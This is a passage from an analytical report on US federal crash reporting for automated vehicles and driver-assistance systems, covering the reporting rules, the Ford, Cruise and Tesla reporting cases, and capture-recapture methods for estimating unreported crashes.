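The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, introduced the $1,000 threshold. Before then, companies had to report every ADS crash. Under the amendment, they also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if a tow-away was the only outcome that made it reportable, and several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have materially different information.

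Companies previously had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a hospital-treated injury or a vulnerable road user, and then had to send an update within ten days. The second amendment, described by Walters and Watkins (2023) in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. The third gave companies five days to report the serious crashes too. Within months of the first order, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), an industry group, had already suggested a single five-day report.

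NHTSA said it agreed because the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days. It also said that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The change probably loses little, because the deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, and learning of it can take much longer than the extra four days.

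The end of nil reports may matter more. Under the earlier versions, a company with no new or updated incidents in a month had to file a report saying so. This put the company's statement on record, and a false statement could bring a penalty. The report covered only incidents the company had heard about, so it didn't prove that no crash had happened. If a company files nothing today, an outsider can't tell whether it had no crashes, missed them or neglected to report them.

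In May 2026, NHTSA estimated how many reports it would receive when it asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for collecting them. It expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year (2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly ones) and 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes. With 445 updates to earlier reports, the total is 9,574 responses. These are forecasts for the next three years, although NHTSA says its Level 2 figure is consistent with what it has received under the new rules.

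NHTSA assumes that a company needs two hours to prepare each report. Its own analysts would spend about 15 minutes each on three quarters of the reports and two hours each on the rest. These reviews would take about 6,600 hours a year, which is the work of a few full-time staff, so NHTSA can realistically look at every report it receives.

### When a company has notice

Every deadline in the General Order starts with notice, which the order defines as "information you have received from any internal or external source and in any form". Examples include vehicle reports, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. An allegation counts as notice "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts", so a carmaker that doubts a customer's claim about an airbag can't wait for its engineers to investigate before it files.

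An operator can learn of a crash before it learns all the consequences. Suppose an ADS operator learns on Monday that its vehicle bumped a van, causing $3,000 of damage, and on Thursday that the van's driver went to hospital. The crash at first belongs in a monthly report, but the hospital visit meets a criterion for five-day reporting, so the five-day deadline starts on Thursday.

The definition uses the word "received" and doesn't say that a person must read the information. If a car sends an airbag signal to its maker's server, the maker has arguably received a vehicle report even if no employee has opened it. However, the General Order doesn't require manufacturers to collect data that stay in the car, or to build cars that can transmit them.

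### From impact to filing

Suppose an empty robotaxi scrapes a parked car on 10 June. Its sensors register the contact, telemetry alerts the operator, and staff watch the video that night, so the operator has notice on the day of the crash. The report is due on 15 July if nobody is hurt and the parked car can still be driven, but on 15 June if the parked car needs to be towed.

Suppose the contact is too faint for the software to flag. The car's owner works out who operates the robotaxi and calls on 3 July. The report is then due in mid-August, more than nine weeks after the crash. If the owner never identifies the operator and nobody reviews the recordings, the operator may never file a report.

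To report a crash, the operator fills in a web form with details such as the vehicle, the damage, and how it learned of the crash, along with a written account of what happened. NHTSA adds the report to a public file that it updates monthly. The file gives the month of the crash but not the day. The operator can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account.

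A fleet operator has good reason to watch its vehicles closely, because it owns or manages them, has to keep them running and may have nobody on board to report a problem. NHTSA expects ADS companies to monitor all their crashes routinely.

The driver of a privately owned car with a Level 2 system usually knows about a crash but has no duty to tell the manufacturer. If the car hits a stopped vehicle on a highway and its airbags deploy, police, paramedics, a tow company and an insurer may all deal with the crash without contacting the manufacturer either. If the car transmits data showing both that the airbags deployed and whether driver assistance was on, the manufacturer can file a report within days. Otherwise, it may have to wait for a complaint or a claim.

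NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a crash may be missing from the data even after the owner complains, if the complaint didn't mention that the system was on and the car supplied no other evidence of it. A manufacturer with incomplete information must report what it has and update the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to look for the missing details.

### The two Ford BlueCruise crashes

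In early 2024, two privately owned Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles in separate fatal crashes while using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend safety rules but not impose them, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

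The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The second happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 am on 3 March. Another Mach-E, travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit, hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a broken-down Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away in either crash.

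Both Fords were enrolled in two telemetry programmes that Ford used to evaluate BlueCruise. Telematic One recorded speed, location and BlueCruise status once a second on approved roads, and sent the data to Ford periodically. Telematic Two sent a short record whenever the driver-monitoring system changed state, for example when it warned a driver to look at the road. A third programme collected data from 911 Assist, Ford's automatic emergency-calling feature. Modules in the cars also stored data, which investigators had to retrieve afterwards.

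| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Telematic One | About ten minutes of the trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematic Two | Last record six seconds before the crash | Last record 23 seconds before the crash |
| 911 Assist | No sign of a call | Call began two seconds after the crash and took about seven minutes to complete |
| BlueCruise module in the car | No record of the crash | Two seconds before the crash and one second after |
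| Driver-monitoring module in the car | Five seconds before the crash and one second after | Five seconds before the crash and one second after |
| How Ford learned | The driver's post on an internet forum, 13 days later | A call for information from the NTSB, 32 days later |

In the San Antonio crash, Telematic Two recorded warnings to the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and eight seconds before impact, and the module in the car showed that he looked ahead for only about one of the last five seconds. But neither telemetry programme sent Ford a signal that the car had crashed, because Ford hadn't designed them to transmit events such as airbag deployment.

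The car's emergency call feature, 911 Assist, could have filled this gap, but it comes switched off, and the owner has to turn it on and pair a phone. San Antonio police received no call from the car, so the feature was probably off. Ford learned of the crash on 8 March, when its staff saw the driver's post on a forum for Mach-E owners. It obtained the police report the next day and filed with NHTSA, so it appears to have met the one-day deadline that applied then. Even so, NHTSA did not learn of the death until two weeks after it happened.

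In Philadelphia, 911 Assist did work, at least in part. After several attempts to connect, it sent a message that included the airbag deployment. The NTSB could not confirm that the city's emergency services received the call, and Ford said it might have gone to a centre across the river in New Jersey. The message did not include BlueCruise's status, so even someone who read it would not have known that this was a Level 2 crash.

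Telematic Two contained the missing information. Its last record showed BlueCruise in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the crash, within the General Order's 30-second window. Together with the airbag deployment, that would have made the crash reportable. It seems possible that both sets of data reached Ford promptly. If so, Ford had the evidence and only needed to combine it. The definition of notice is unclear on whether two separate records count if nobody has matched them.

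On 2 April, a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had experience with BlueCruise. The NTSB then contacted Ford, which learned of the crash on 4 April. If the officer hadn't asked, Ford might have taken even longer to find out.

These delays fit the way Ford normally finds crashes. At least 92 per cent of the incidents it screens come through its insurance service programme, and it also checks complaints to NHTSA, news reports and social media. From July 2021 to December 2025 it reported 35 Level 2 incidents, 16 of which it learned about from drivers or their representatives. Ford listed telemetry as the source for only two. One involved a test of a system under development, and the driver reported the other, according to Ford's report. The source of 11 is unknown. Ford may therefore never have found a customer's reportable crash through telemetry alone.

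Partly because the number of reports varies so much between manufacturers, the NTSB concluded that crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably underreported. It also found that without Ford's voluntary help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

### The dispute over the rules in 2026

The NTSB published its findings in March 2026, while NHTSA was taking comments on whether to continue the General Order for another three years. NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order with changes.

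Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that tests cars, wants companies to have to report any crash they could detect. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to carry telemetry that alerts the manufacturer to every crash that meets the reporting criteria. Consumer Reports' proposal might have made Ford match its records after the Philadelphia crash, but it would probably have done little in San Antonio, where the car sent no crash signal. Mandatory telemetry would have covered both crashes.

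A duty to report what a company could detect would, on its own, reward manufacturers for collecting less data, as would a rule based on the contents of logs. Requiring the telemetry as well would remove that reward. But this would apply only to new cars, and older ones without the telemetry would stay on the road for years. The requirement would also raise a question of consent. Ford's drivers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can withdraw consent later and keep using the system. A mandatory crash signal would have to override that choice or leave some gaps in the data.

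The NTSB also wants cars to record whether a Level 2 system was available and switched on, what warnings it gave and whether it had faults. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash. US regulators had planned to consider something similar, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants fewer crashes reported and more time to report them. It would end Level 2 reports, exclude minor property damage, set the deadline at five business days instead of five calendar days, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in the UN rule on Level 2 systems. It argues that Level 2 reports should end because the driver remains responsible and NHTSA's other sources are enough. It also says that roughly half of new vehicles offered such a system by model year 2025, and that a duty covering so much of the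 fleet should come from a regulation, after public consultation, rather than from an order.

NHTSA kept the General Order unchanged. It refused to drop crash reporting for Level 2 driver assistance because those reports had informed numerous investigations and the technology was still developing. This is convincing, since the older rule doesn't identify the vehicles that have these systems. The Alliance's point about consultation is stronger, because NHTSA designed the order for emerging technology and driver assistance is now an ordinary feature of new cars.

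NHTSA justified the 30-second window by saying that drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether the system is on. It also wanted to keep new reports comparable with old ones. The Ford crashes suggest another reason. BlueCruise was on at impact in both, but the last telemetry records came six and 23 seconds earlier. Under a five-second rule, neither record alone would have made its crash reportable.

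NHTSA kept the definition of notice unchanged because it is already broad, covers information from any source and has changed little since 2021. The definition is broad about information a company has received, but that doesn't address Consumer Reports' concern about information a company could have found. NHTSA also declined to require independent checks of the reports, because verification would delay them and it wants them while the evidence is fresh. It looks for missing reports by comparing companies' filings against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

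Some commenters wanted companies to report near misses or the distances their vehicles travel. NHTSA replied that reporting near misses would add to the burden, and that the General Order is an early-warning system for defects, so it doesn't need to support comparisons between companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. In response to proposals for automatic verification, it also said that requirements for new hardware or software fall outside a reporting scheme. The same reasoning would apply to the NTSB's telemetry, which would probably need a separate vehicle standard.

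The current order lasts for three years from 24 April 2025. In May 2026 NHTSA was planning to turn it into a permanent regulation, listed as RIN 2127-AM63, but had not yet published a proposal. It said it would reconsider the 30-second window as part of that work. A regulation could continue beyond April 2028 without another order, and it could apply to every company that makes or operates these systems, including new companies that NHTSA has not yet added to its list.

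## How complete and accurate the US crash reports are

Companies report Level 2 and ADS crashes on the same form, but the Level 2 data probably omit many crashes. The ADS data probably omit fewer, though most entries describe incidents so minor that human drivers would seldom report them to the police.

### One company files most Level 2 reports

After the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB compared how many Level 2 crashes each carmaker had reported from July 2021 to December 2025.

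| Carmakers | Level 2 crashes reported by each |
|---|---|
| Nine carmakers | Fewer than 10 |
| Eight carmakers | 10 to 31 |
| One carmaker | 60 |
| One carmaker | 99 |
| Tesla | 2,439 |

Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the total, leaving only about 430 crashes for the other 19 companies. Heavier use of driver assistance could explain part of the difference. Lambert believes that Teslas cover more miles with these systems on than any other make (*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, 2026). But Level 2 systems are common in other makes too. A joint study by NHTSA and nine other carmakers found that 54 per cent of those companies' 2023 models had lane centring, which together with adaptive cruise control makes a Level 2 system.

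The NTSB thought the gap was too large for differences in the systems' performance to explain, and pointed to telemetry as an explanation. Tesla listed telemetry as its source for 83 per cent of its reports. The NTSB's figures imply that the other carmakers together did so for only about a quarter of theirs. Across all companies, about 12 per cent of reports came from complaints and claims, and less than 3 per cent each from police, the media, field reports and testing. Without the telemetry reports, Tesla's share falls from 85 to about 56 per cent, but this adjustment is rough because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes in other ways.

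Better telemetry can therefore make a company look more dangerous. Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable crashes. The first carmaker's cars send crash data automatically, so it learns of 90 per cent and files 900 reports. The second relies on customers' complaints, learns of 10 per cent and files 100. If the first then halves its crashes to 500, it will still file 450 reports, more than four times as many as the second, with half as many crashes.

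This disparity helped persuade the NTSB that the Level 2 database is probably missing crashes. NHTSA tells readers of its website not to assume the data are statistically representative.

Even the size of the Level 2 database is uncertain. The NTSB's figures imply about 2,870 crashes in four and a half years, or roughly 640 a year. Yet NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and says this is consistent with what it has received since June 2025. Part of the difference may be that NHTSA counts reports and the NTSB counts crashes. Reporting also seems to have accelerated, since Lambert put Tesla's total at nearly 4,000 crashes by September 2026. Such a steep rise could come from more driving with the systems on, more crashes per mile or better detection, and it isn't possible to separate these causes using the reports alone.

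### ADS reports include many minor incidents

ADS operators are much better placed to know about their crashes. Their vehicles carry several cameras and other sensors, and NHTSA says that companies can generally report ADS crashes promptly and in detail. This is good reason to expect a fairly complete record, but it doesn't measure how complete the record is. An operator can take weeks to notice a light contact, as happened when another car struck a parked Waymo's mirror, and nobody outside the companies knows how many they never notice.

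The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, told NHTSA about a forthcoming study that compares highly automated vehicles with human drivers (IIHS, 2026). The researchers excluded 25 per cent of the unique records in the ADS reports because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving the vehicle manually, or there had been no crash. They then excluded 78 per cent of the remaining crashes as less severe than those people typically report to the police.

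Out of every 1,000 unique records, this would leave about 165:

1,000 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.78) = 165

Comparing all 1,000 records with police statistics on human drivers would therefore make the automated vehicles look about six times worse than a like-for-like comparison would. A company can still be right to report a crash that the like-for-like comparison excludes. The General Order covers crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a person takes over, so some reportable crashes happen under manual control. Minor contacts can also reveal a defect before it hurts anyone. But before making the comparison, a researcher has to sort the records by hand, often by reading the written accounts.

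### Errors and gaps in the entries

Companies have sometimes recorded an ADS as a Level 2 system, or the reverse. At first NHTSA made this worse by sorting crashes by the system installed in the car, which might not be the one in use. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on Level 2 crashes omitted one fatal crash from its count because the company had left the field for installed systems blank. NHTSA now sorts crashes by the system in use and has a separate file for those where the company didn't report the type of system, so a search of the Level 2 file alone will miss them.

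The field for the system in use records whether automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it doesn't show whether a person was driving at impact. It also groups Levels 3, 4 and 5 together, although a Level 3 car needs a driver who can take over and a Level 4 robotaxi doesn't. IIHS has asked NHTSA to record the exact level in use immediately before impact.

Missing information about injuries is a bigger problem for Level 2 data. In the 2022 summary, companies had reported how badly people were hurt in only 98 of 392 crashes. Eleven of those 98 involved a death or serious injury. Treating the unknown cases as harmless gives a serious crash rate of 2.8 per cent, and ignoring them gives 11.2 per cent, but neither method is reliable. A car's telemetry can show that an airbag deployed without showing whether anyone was hurt, so the companies that detect the most crashes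 may also submit the most reports with unknown injuries.

These gaps arise partly because the General Order puts speed ahead of verification. NHTSA expects updates for 9 per cent of Level 2 reports and 4 per cent of the five-day ADS reports. The ADS figure may be lower because those operators start with better data, which makes their first reports more complete.

One crash can also produce several entries. Under the earlier rules, a carmaker might file a first report and a ten-day update, while the supplier of its driver assistance system filed a third report. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared incident number so that readers can group them. If the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong, the incident number may be too, and the crash may be counted twice in the totals. IIHS found many duplicates, often with conflicting information. The June 2025 limit on reports from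 a second company should reduce the number of duplicates.

Some errors arose when NHTSA published the data. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, stray characters cut off some written accounts in the first release, in June 2022. A system fault left a report by Zoox, a robotaxi company, out of a later release. For a time in 2023, different versions of the same report could appear in different files. NHTSA corrected all three problems, but old downloads may still contain them.

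### What Cruise left out

The most serious known error in the ADS reports was an omission by Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. It braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

The car's software then classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which would have been sensible after a minor knock from another vehicle. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

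Cruise staff had seen video of the dragging by the next morning, but the company left the dragging out of both its one-day report and its ten-day update to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. In November, Cruise began a recall of 950 vehicles to correct the software.

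In 2024 the company agreed to three penalties:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, for withholding information about the crash
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, under an order that also required a plan for better reporting
- a criminal fine of $500,000, under an agreement with the US Justice Department in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation

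Cruise filed its reports promptly, and a check for blank fields or late filing wouldn't have exposed the problem. The company reported that its car had hit a pedestrian, in a collision that began with another driver's mistake, but left out what the automated system did next, which was the failure NHTSA most needed to know about. Robotaxis record so much that an investigator who obtains the video can usually establish what happened, but the General Order doesn't require companies to submit video with their reports. The penalties give companies a reason to be candid, although $2.1 million was a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors.

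### Tesla's late Level 2 reports

Tesla has the most extensive crash telemetry of any company in the Level 2 data, but NHTSA has found problems with its reports too. The agency opened an audit on 19 August 2025. Its opening notice, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025), said that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla submitted many of them in a single batch and others over time. It attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

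NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the first version of its questions to Tesla, lists 123 possibly delayed reports, equal to about 5 per cent of the crashes Tesla had reported by the end of 2025. NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, and whether system outages or faulty communication modules in the cars had delayed the information.

The public record was months late, and whether Tesla broke the rules could depend on the cause. If a faulty module never sent the data, Tesla arguably had no notice and the deadline hadn't started. If the data reached Tesla's servers but employees didn't see them because a database search failed, Tesla arguably had notice and missed the deadline.

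NHTSA also said in September that it had received information alleging that Tesla might not have reported some crashes described in customers' claims. In a revised letter on 10 October, it asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. According to a news article, Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver. NHTSA also asked how Tesla handles a complaint or lawsuit that Tesla's own telemetry doesn't support, since even an unverified allegation counts as notice of a crash.

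According to the same letter, Tesla had discovered that some data sources meant to identify reportable crashes weren't working as intended, and had begun searching its older data. Tesla sent a first response on 21 November 2025. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them and that hostile people could use them to "smear Tesla's brand". NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a penalty in the audit since then.

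Readers of the public data can't check whether companies met the reporting deadlines, because NHTSA publishes the month of each event but not the day. Late reports also distort trends. A month that shows few crashes when NHTSA first publishes the data may show many more a year later, after a company has searched its old records.

### Why the series breaks in June 2025

The third amendment changed which crashes companies must report, so comparing totals from before and after 16 June 2025 can mislead. Suppose a robotaxi operator has 100 crashes a month, and in 30 of them another vehicle bumps the robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage. Before the amendment, the operator had to report all 100. It now reports 70, so its reported total falls by 30 per cent even though its vehicles are no safer.

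Level 2 totals lost a different group of crashes, those reportable only because a vehicle was towed. NHTSA also changed how its charts sort crashes by type of system. It publishes the newer reports in separate files, so a researcher who downloads only the current files will miss the first four years.

One way to compare the two periods is to count only outcomes that companies had to report throughout, such as airbag deployments. This removes the effect of the new thresholds but not of changes in detection. If Tesla has fixed its data collection, it will report a larger share of its crashes than before, so its cars may appear to have become more dangerous.

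The amendment improves the ADS data for some purposes by removing many minor collisions, but IIHS is unsure whether the new threshold matches what drivers report to the police. It wants the public file to show whether a crash belonged in a five-day or a monthly report, because the five-day crashes are closer to the standard for police reports.

### What companies keep out of public view

Lambert found that Tesla withholds the written account in 99.9 per cent of its Level 2 crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the road was one the system was designed for. Since Tesla files most of the Level 2 reports, the public can't read what happened in most of these crashes.

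NHTSA receives the full text, so it can still look for defects, but these redactions affect researchers, journalists and crash victims who want to check its work. Lambert tries to match redacted reports to news stories about fatal crashes by city, vehicle, month and time. This can link a report to a known crash, but it works best for fatal crashes that a local newspaper covered.

Tesla was the only operator that redacted the written accounts of all its ADS crashes, until it released all 17 in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, the automated system was not at fault in most of them, so the redactions had mainly hidden information that favoured Tesla. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. The operator-type field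 doesn't distinguish remote driving from remote advice, so without the written accounts a reader could easily have blamed the automation for those crashes.

Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argues that companies should rarely if ever be able to withhold the details of a crash on a public road. IIHS wants NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole accounts of crashes. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it will keep reviewing what it can publish. A redaction shows only that the company has claimed confidentiality, and NHTSA may not have ruled on the claim. Tesla's case for confidentiality is hard to defend because its largest competitors publish the same kind of account, and Tesla now does so itself for its robotaxis.

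### Comparisons with other records

The best test of completeness would be to take crashes from an independent source, identify those that met the General Order's criteria, and count how many the companies had reported. No published study appears to have done this on a large scale for either type of system, so there is no reliable estimate of the share of qualifying crashes that companies report. NHTSA's May 2026 notice doesn't include the number of missing reports the agency finds through its own comparisons.

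The main obstacle to complete reports on Level 2 systems is that the police often can't tell whether driver assistance was on. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) examined Texas crash reports from March 2023 to July 2024. Officers recorded some form of automation in 4,645 vehicles, or 0.23 per cent of those in crashes. They recorded roughly 500 of these 4,645 (about 11 per cent) as Level 2 and left the level unknown for 48 per cent. The researchers suspected underreporting because the insurance industry estimates that far more cars have such features.

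Differing definitions also make it hard to check the federal reports against state records. Pennsylvania's crash form counts blind spot warnings as "partial automation", although a car with only that feature has no Level 2 system. A researcher who compared Pennsylvania's records with the reports filed under the General Order would therefore find many crashes that seemed to be missing but never had to be reported.

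State records of ADS crashes are more detailed, but California's come from the same companies that report to NHTSA. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reviewed 305 California reports filed between December 2019 and November 2022 and identified 145 crashes in San Francisco in which the automation was on or had disengaged just before impact. The reports gave no collision type for 42 per cent of these crashes and often described damage only to the automated vehicle. Matching these records to the federal data could expose contradictions between two reports by the same company, but it would rarely reveal a crash that the company had missed.

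Other researchers compare groups of crashes without matching individual ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the General Order's ADS files with a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method can show whether automated vehicles have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, but not what share of the reportable crashes reached NHTSA.

### Early warning or scorecard

The reports are useful for deciding whether a pattern deserves investigation. When NHTSA began examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, was committing traffic violations such as mishandling signals, it cited 14 General Order reports that might relate to the problem. It also had 62 complaints and four media reports. A group of similar crashes was enough reason to ask Tesla for more information, and NHTSA didn't need to know how many miles the cars had driven or how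 many similar crashes it had missed.

The reports are much less useful for deciding which company is safer, because the General Order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Suppose one robotaxi operator reports 60 crashes after driving 30 million miles, and another reports 20 after driving 5 million. The first has two crashes per million miles and the second has four, but a reader of the public files sees only the crash counts, which make the second look safer.

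Even for ADS vehicles, mileage alone wouldn't be enough to compare two operators' safety, because one might work in a crowded city centre while the other drives mainly on quiet suburban roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that raw counts combine a system's behaviour with the scale and conditions of its use. Researchers can make better comparisons when a company publishes its mileage separately, as in a study that compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers.

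For Level 2 systems, mileage figures could even make a misleading comparison look more trustworthy. Suppose that in the earlier example, after the first carmaker has halved its crashes, each carmaker's customers drove 100 million miles with the system on. The reports would show 4.5 crashes per million miles for the first carmaker and one for the second. The true rates would be five and ten, so the reports would rank the two carmakers in the wrong order.

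NHTSA doesn't claim that the reports support such rankings. It turned down the requests to collect mileage because it sees the order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare performance, and because collecting the figures would add to the burden.

That answer is fair for Level 2 systems, where crash detection has to improve first, but it is less convincing for ADS operators, which run fleets and presumably know how far their vehicles travel. IIHS wants monthly mileage by location. If each of the 67 ADS companies that NHTSA expects to hear from spent two hours a month on this, the work would take about 1,600 hours a year, compared with the 19,208 hours NHTSA expects companies to spend on the whole scheme. That modest amount of extra work would let researchers calculate crash rates for every operator instead of only those that choose to publish their mileage.

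Incomplete data also make it harder for NHTSA to spot defects early. Fourteen reports of similar crashes can justify an investigation even if the company failed to report 50 others, but NHTSA can't notice a pattern in crashes it never hears about. If a defect caused 20 reportable crashes, a carmaker that detects 90 per cent of them would file about 18 reports, and a carmaker that detects 10 per cent would file about two. NHTSA would probably investigate the first carmaker but might see nothing unusual about the second.

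## Estimating unreported failures from existing records

Researchers can sometimes use existing crash records to estimate how many crashes were never reported to NHTSA. They can compare two incomplete lists, scale up from serious crashes, or adjust for reports that usually arrive late. The arithmetic is simple, but each method depends on assumptions that are especially likely to be false for unwitnessed failures.

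### Comparing two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. With crashes, two lists take the place of the two catches. Suppose list A has 120 crashes, list B has 90, and 60 are on both. List A therefore contains two thirds of the crashes on list B. If it also contains two thirds of all crashes, the total is 180. For lists of size A and B with M matches:

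total = A × B ÷ M = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. The two lists together hold 150 different crashes (120 + 90 − 60), so about 30 are on neither.

With few matches, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too high, and with none it means dividing by zero. The Chapman estimator reduces the problem by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result:

total = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (M + 1) − 1 = 121 × 91 ÷ 61 − 1 ≈ 179.5

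The correction makes almost no difference here, but if the lists had 12 and 9 crashes with a single match, Lincoln-Petersen would give an estimate of 108 crashes and Chapman 64. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the Chapman estimate in the larger example runs from about 161 to 198. That interval accounts only for chance variation, and wrong assumptions can cause much larger errors.

Road safety researchers use the method where official records are poor. In Bamako, Mali, the estimated number of road victims was twice the police count and four times the health facility count, according to *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*.

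Both lists have to cover the same kind of crash in the same place and period, and the researcher has to match their entries correctly. If the researcher missed 10 of the 60 matches, the estimated total would rise from 180 crashes to 216, and the estimated number on neither list would rise from 30 to 56. Such mistakes are likely with the federal crash reports, because NHTSA withholds the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Waymo makes its own crashes easier to match by publishing the day and location.

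Capture-recapture estimates can also contain arithmetic errors. In January 2026, *PLOS One* retracted a study that used the method to estimate road deaths and injuries in Ethiopia. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), states that the estimates did not follow from the study's own counts of matched and unmatched police and hospital records.

### When the lists are linked

The Lincoln-Petersen formula also assumes that a crash on list A is no more likely than any other crash to be on list B. Police and insurance records break this assumption, since a driver who calls the police is also more likely to make a claim. This increases the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low.

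A US survey indicates how large the error can be. Interviewers asked people directly about their crashes, so they heard about damage that nobody had reported to the police or an insurer. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the results for damaged vehicles in which nobody was hurt.

| | Police knew | Police did not know |
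|---|---|---|
| Insurer knew | 58.4% | 20.4% |
| Insurer did not know | 5.8% | 15.3% |

Someone with only the police and insurance lists would be missing the 15.3 per cent. The Lincoln-Petersen formula, rearranged to give the number on neither list, would put it at:

on neither = only on A × only on B ÷ on both = 20.4 × 5.8 ÷ 58.4 ≈ 2.0

The survey found more than seven times as much. People's memories would have to be very bad to explain a gap that large. If lists A and B in the first example were as closely linked as these two, about 225 crashes would be missing from both lists, instead of 30.

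The opposite error, an overestimate, occurs when being on one list makes a crash less likely to be on the other. *drpop* (2021) gives the example of two hospitals, where a patient seen at one may be unlikely to go to the other. The General Order now has a similar effect, because NHTSA seldom requires a second company to report the same crash. A researcher who treated the reports of a robotaxi developer and its contractor as two lists would find few matches and wrongly conclude that many crashes were missing.

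Lists can also be linked because some crashes are easier to notice than others. Suppose a city has 100 serious crashes and 200 minor ones, and each of two lists independently catches 90 per cent of the serious crashes and 20 per cent of the minor ones. Each list then has 130 crashes, with 89 on both, and the formula gives 190 when the true total is 300. Separate estimates for serious and minor crashes would give 100 and 200, both correct.

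*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that ignoring such differences can bias the result in arbitrary ways. Splitting the data helps only if the records include the characteristics that matter, and crash reports often leave injuries unknown. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in Gaza, presents a way to adjust for individual characteristics that are missing from some records.

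### What a third list adds

A researcher with three lists can measure some of the links between them. Suppose an insurer supplies list C, with 80 crashes. Of these, 20 are on both A and B, 20 on A but not B, 10 on B but not A, and 30 on neither. Those 30 bring the number of known crashes to 180, so the two-list estimate of the total must have been too low.

List C can also be used to measure how closely A and B are linked. If they were independent, about 10 of the crashes on C (20 × 10 ÷ 20) would be on neither A nor B, but 30 are, three times as many. Of the crashes not on C, 40 are on both A and B, 40 only on A and 20 only on B. If A and B were independent, 20 more (40 × 20 ÷ 40) would be on no list. Multiplying by the same factor of three gives 60 unlisted crashes, for a total of 240.

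Researchers usually account for links between lists with log-linear models, which can include a term for each link. *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* matched crashes across several databases by date, allowing a difference of two days, and then used these models for 2,590 cyclists in New Zealand.

The example with list C still assumes that A and B are linked just as strongly among the crashes C missed as among those it recorded, which nobody can check from the lists. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) finds that the choice of assumption can greatly change the estimate. It reanalyses four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, which together recorded 4,400 deaths. Assuming that two of the lists were independent gave an estimated total of about 9,700, while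 a standard assumption about how all four lists interact gave about 16,900.

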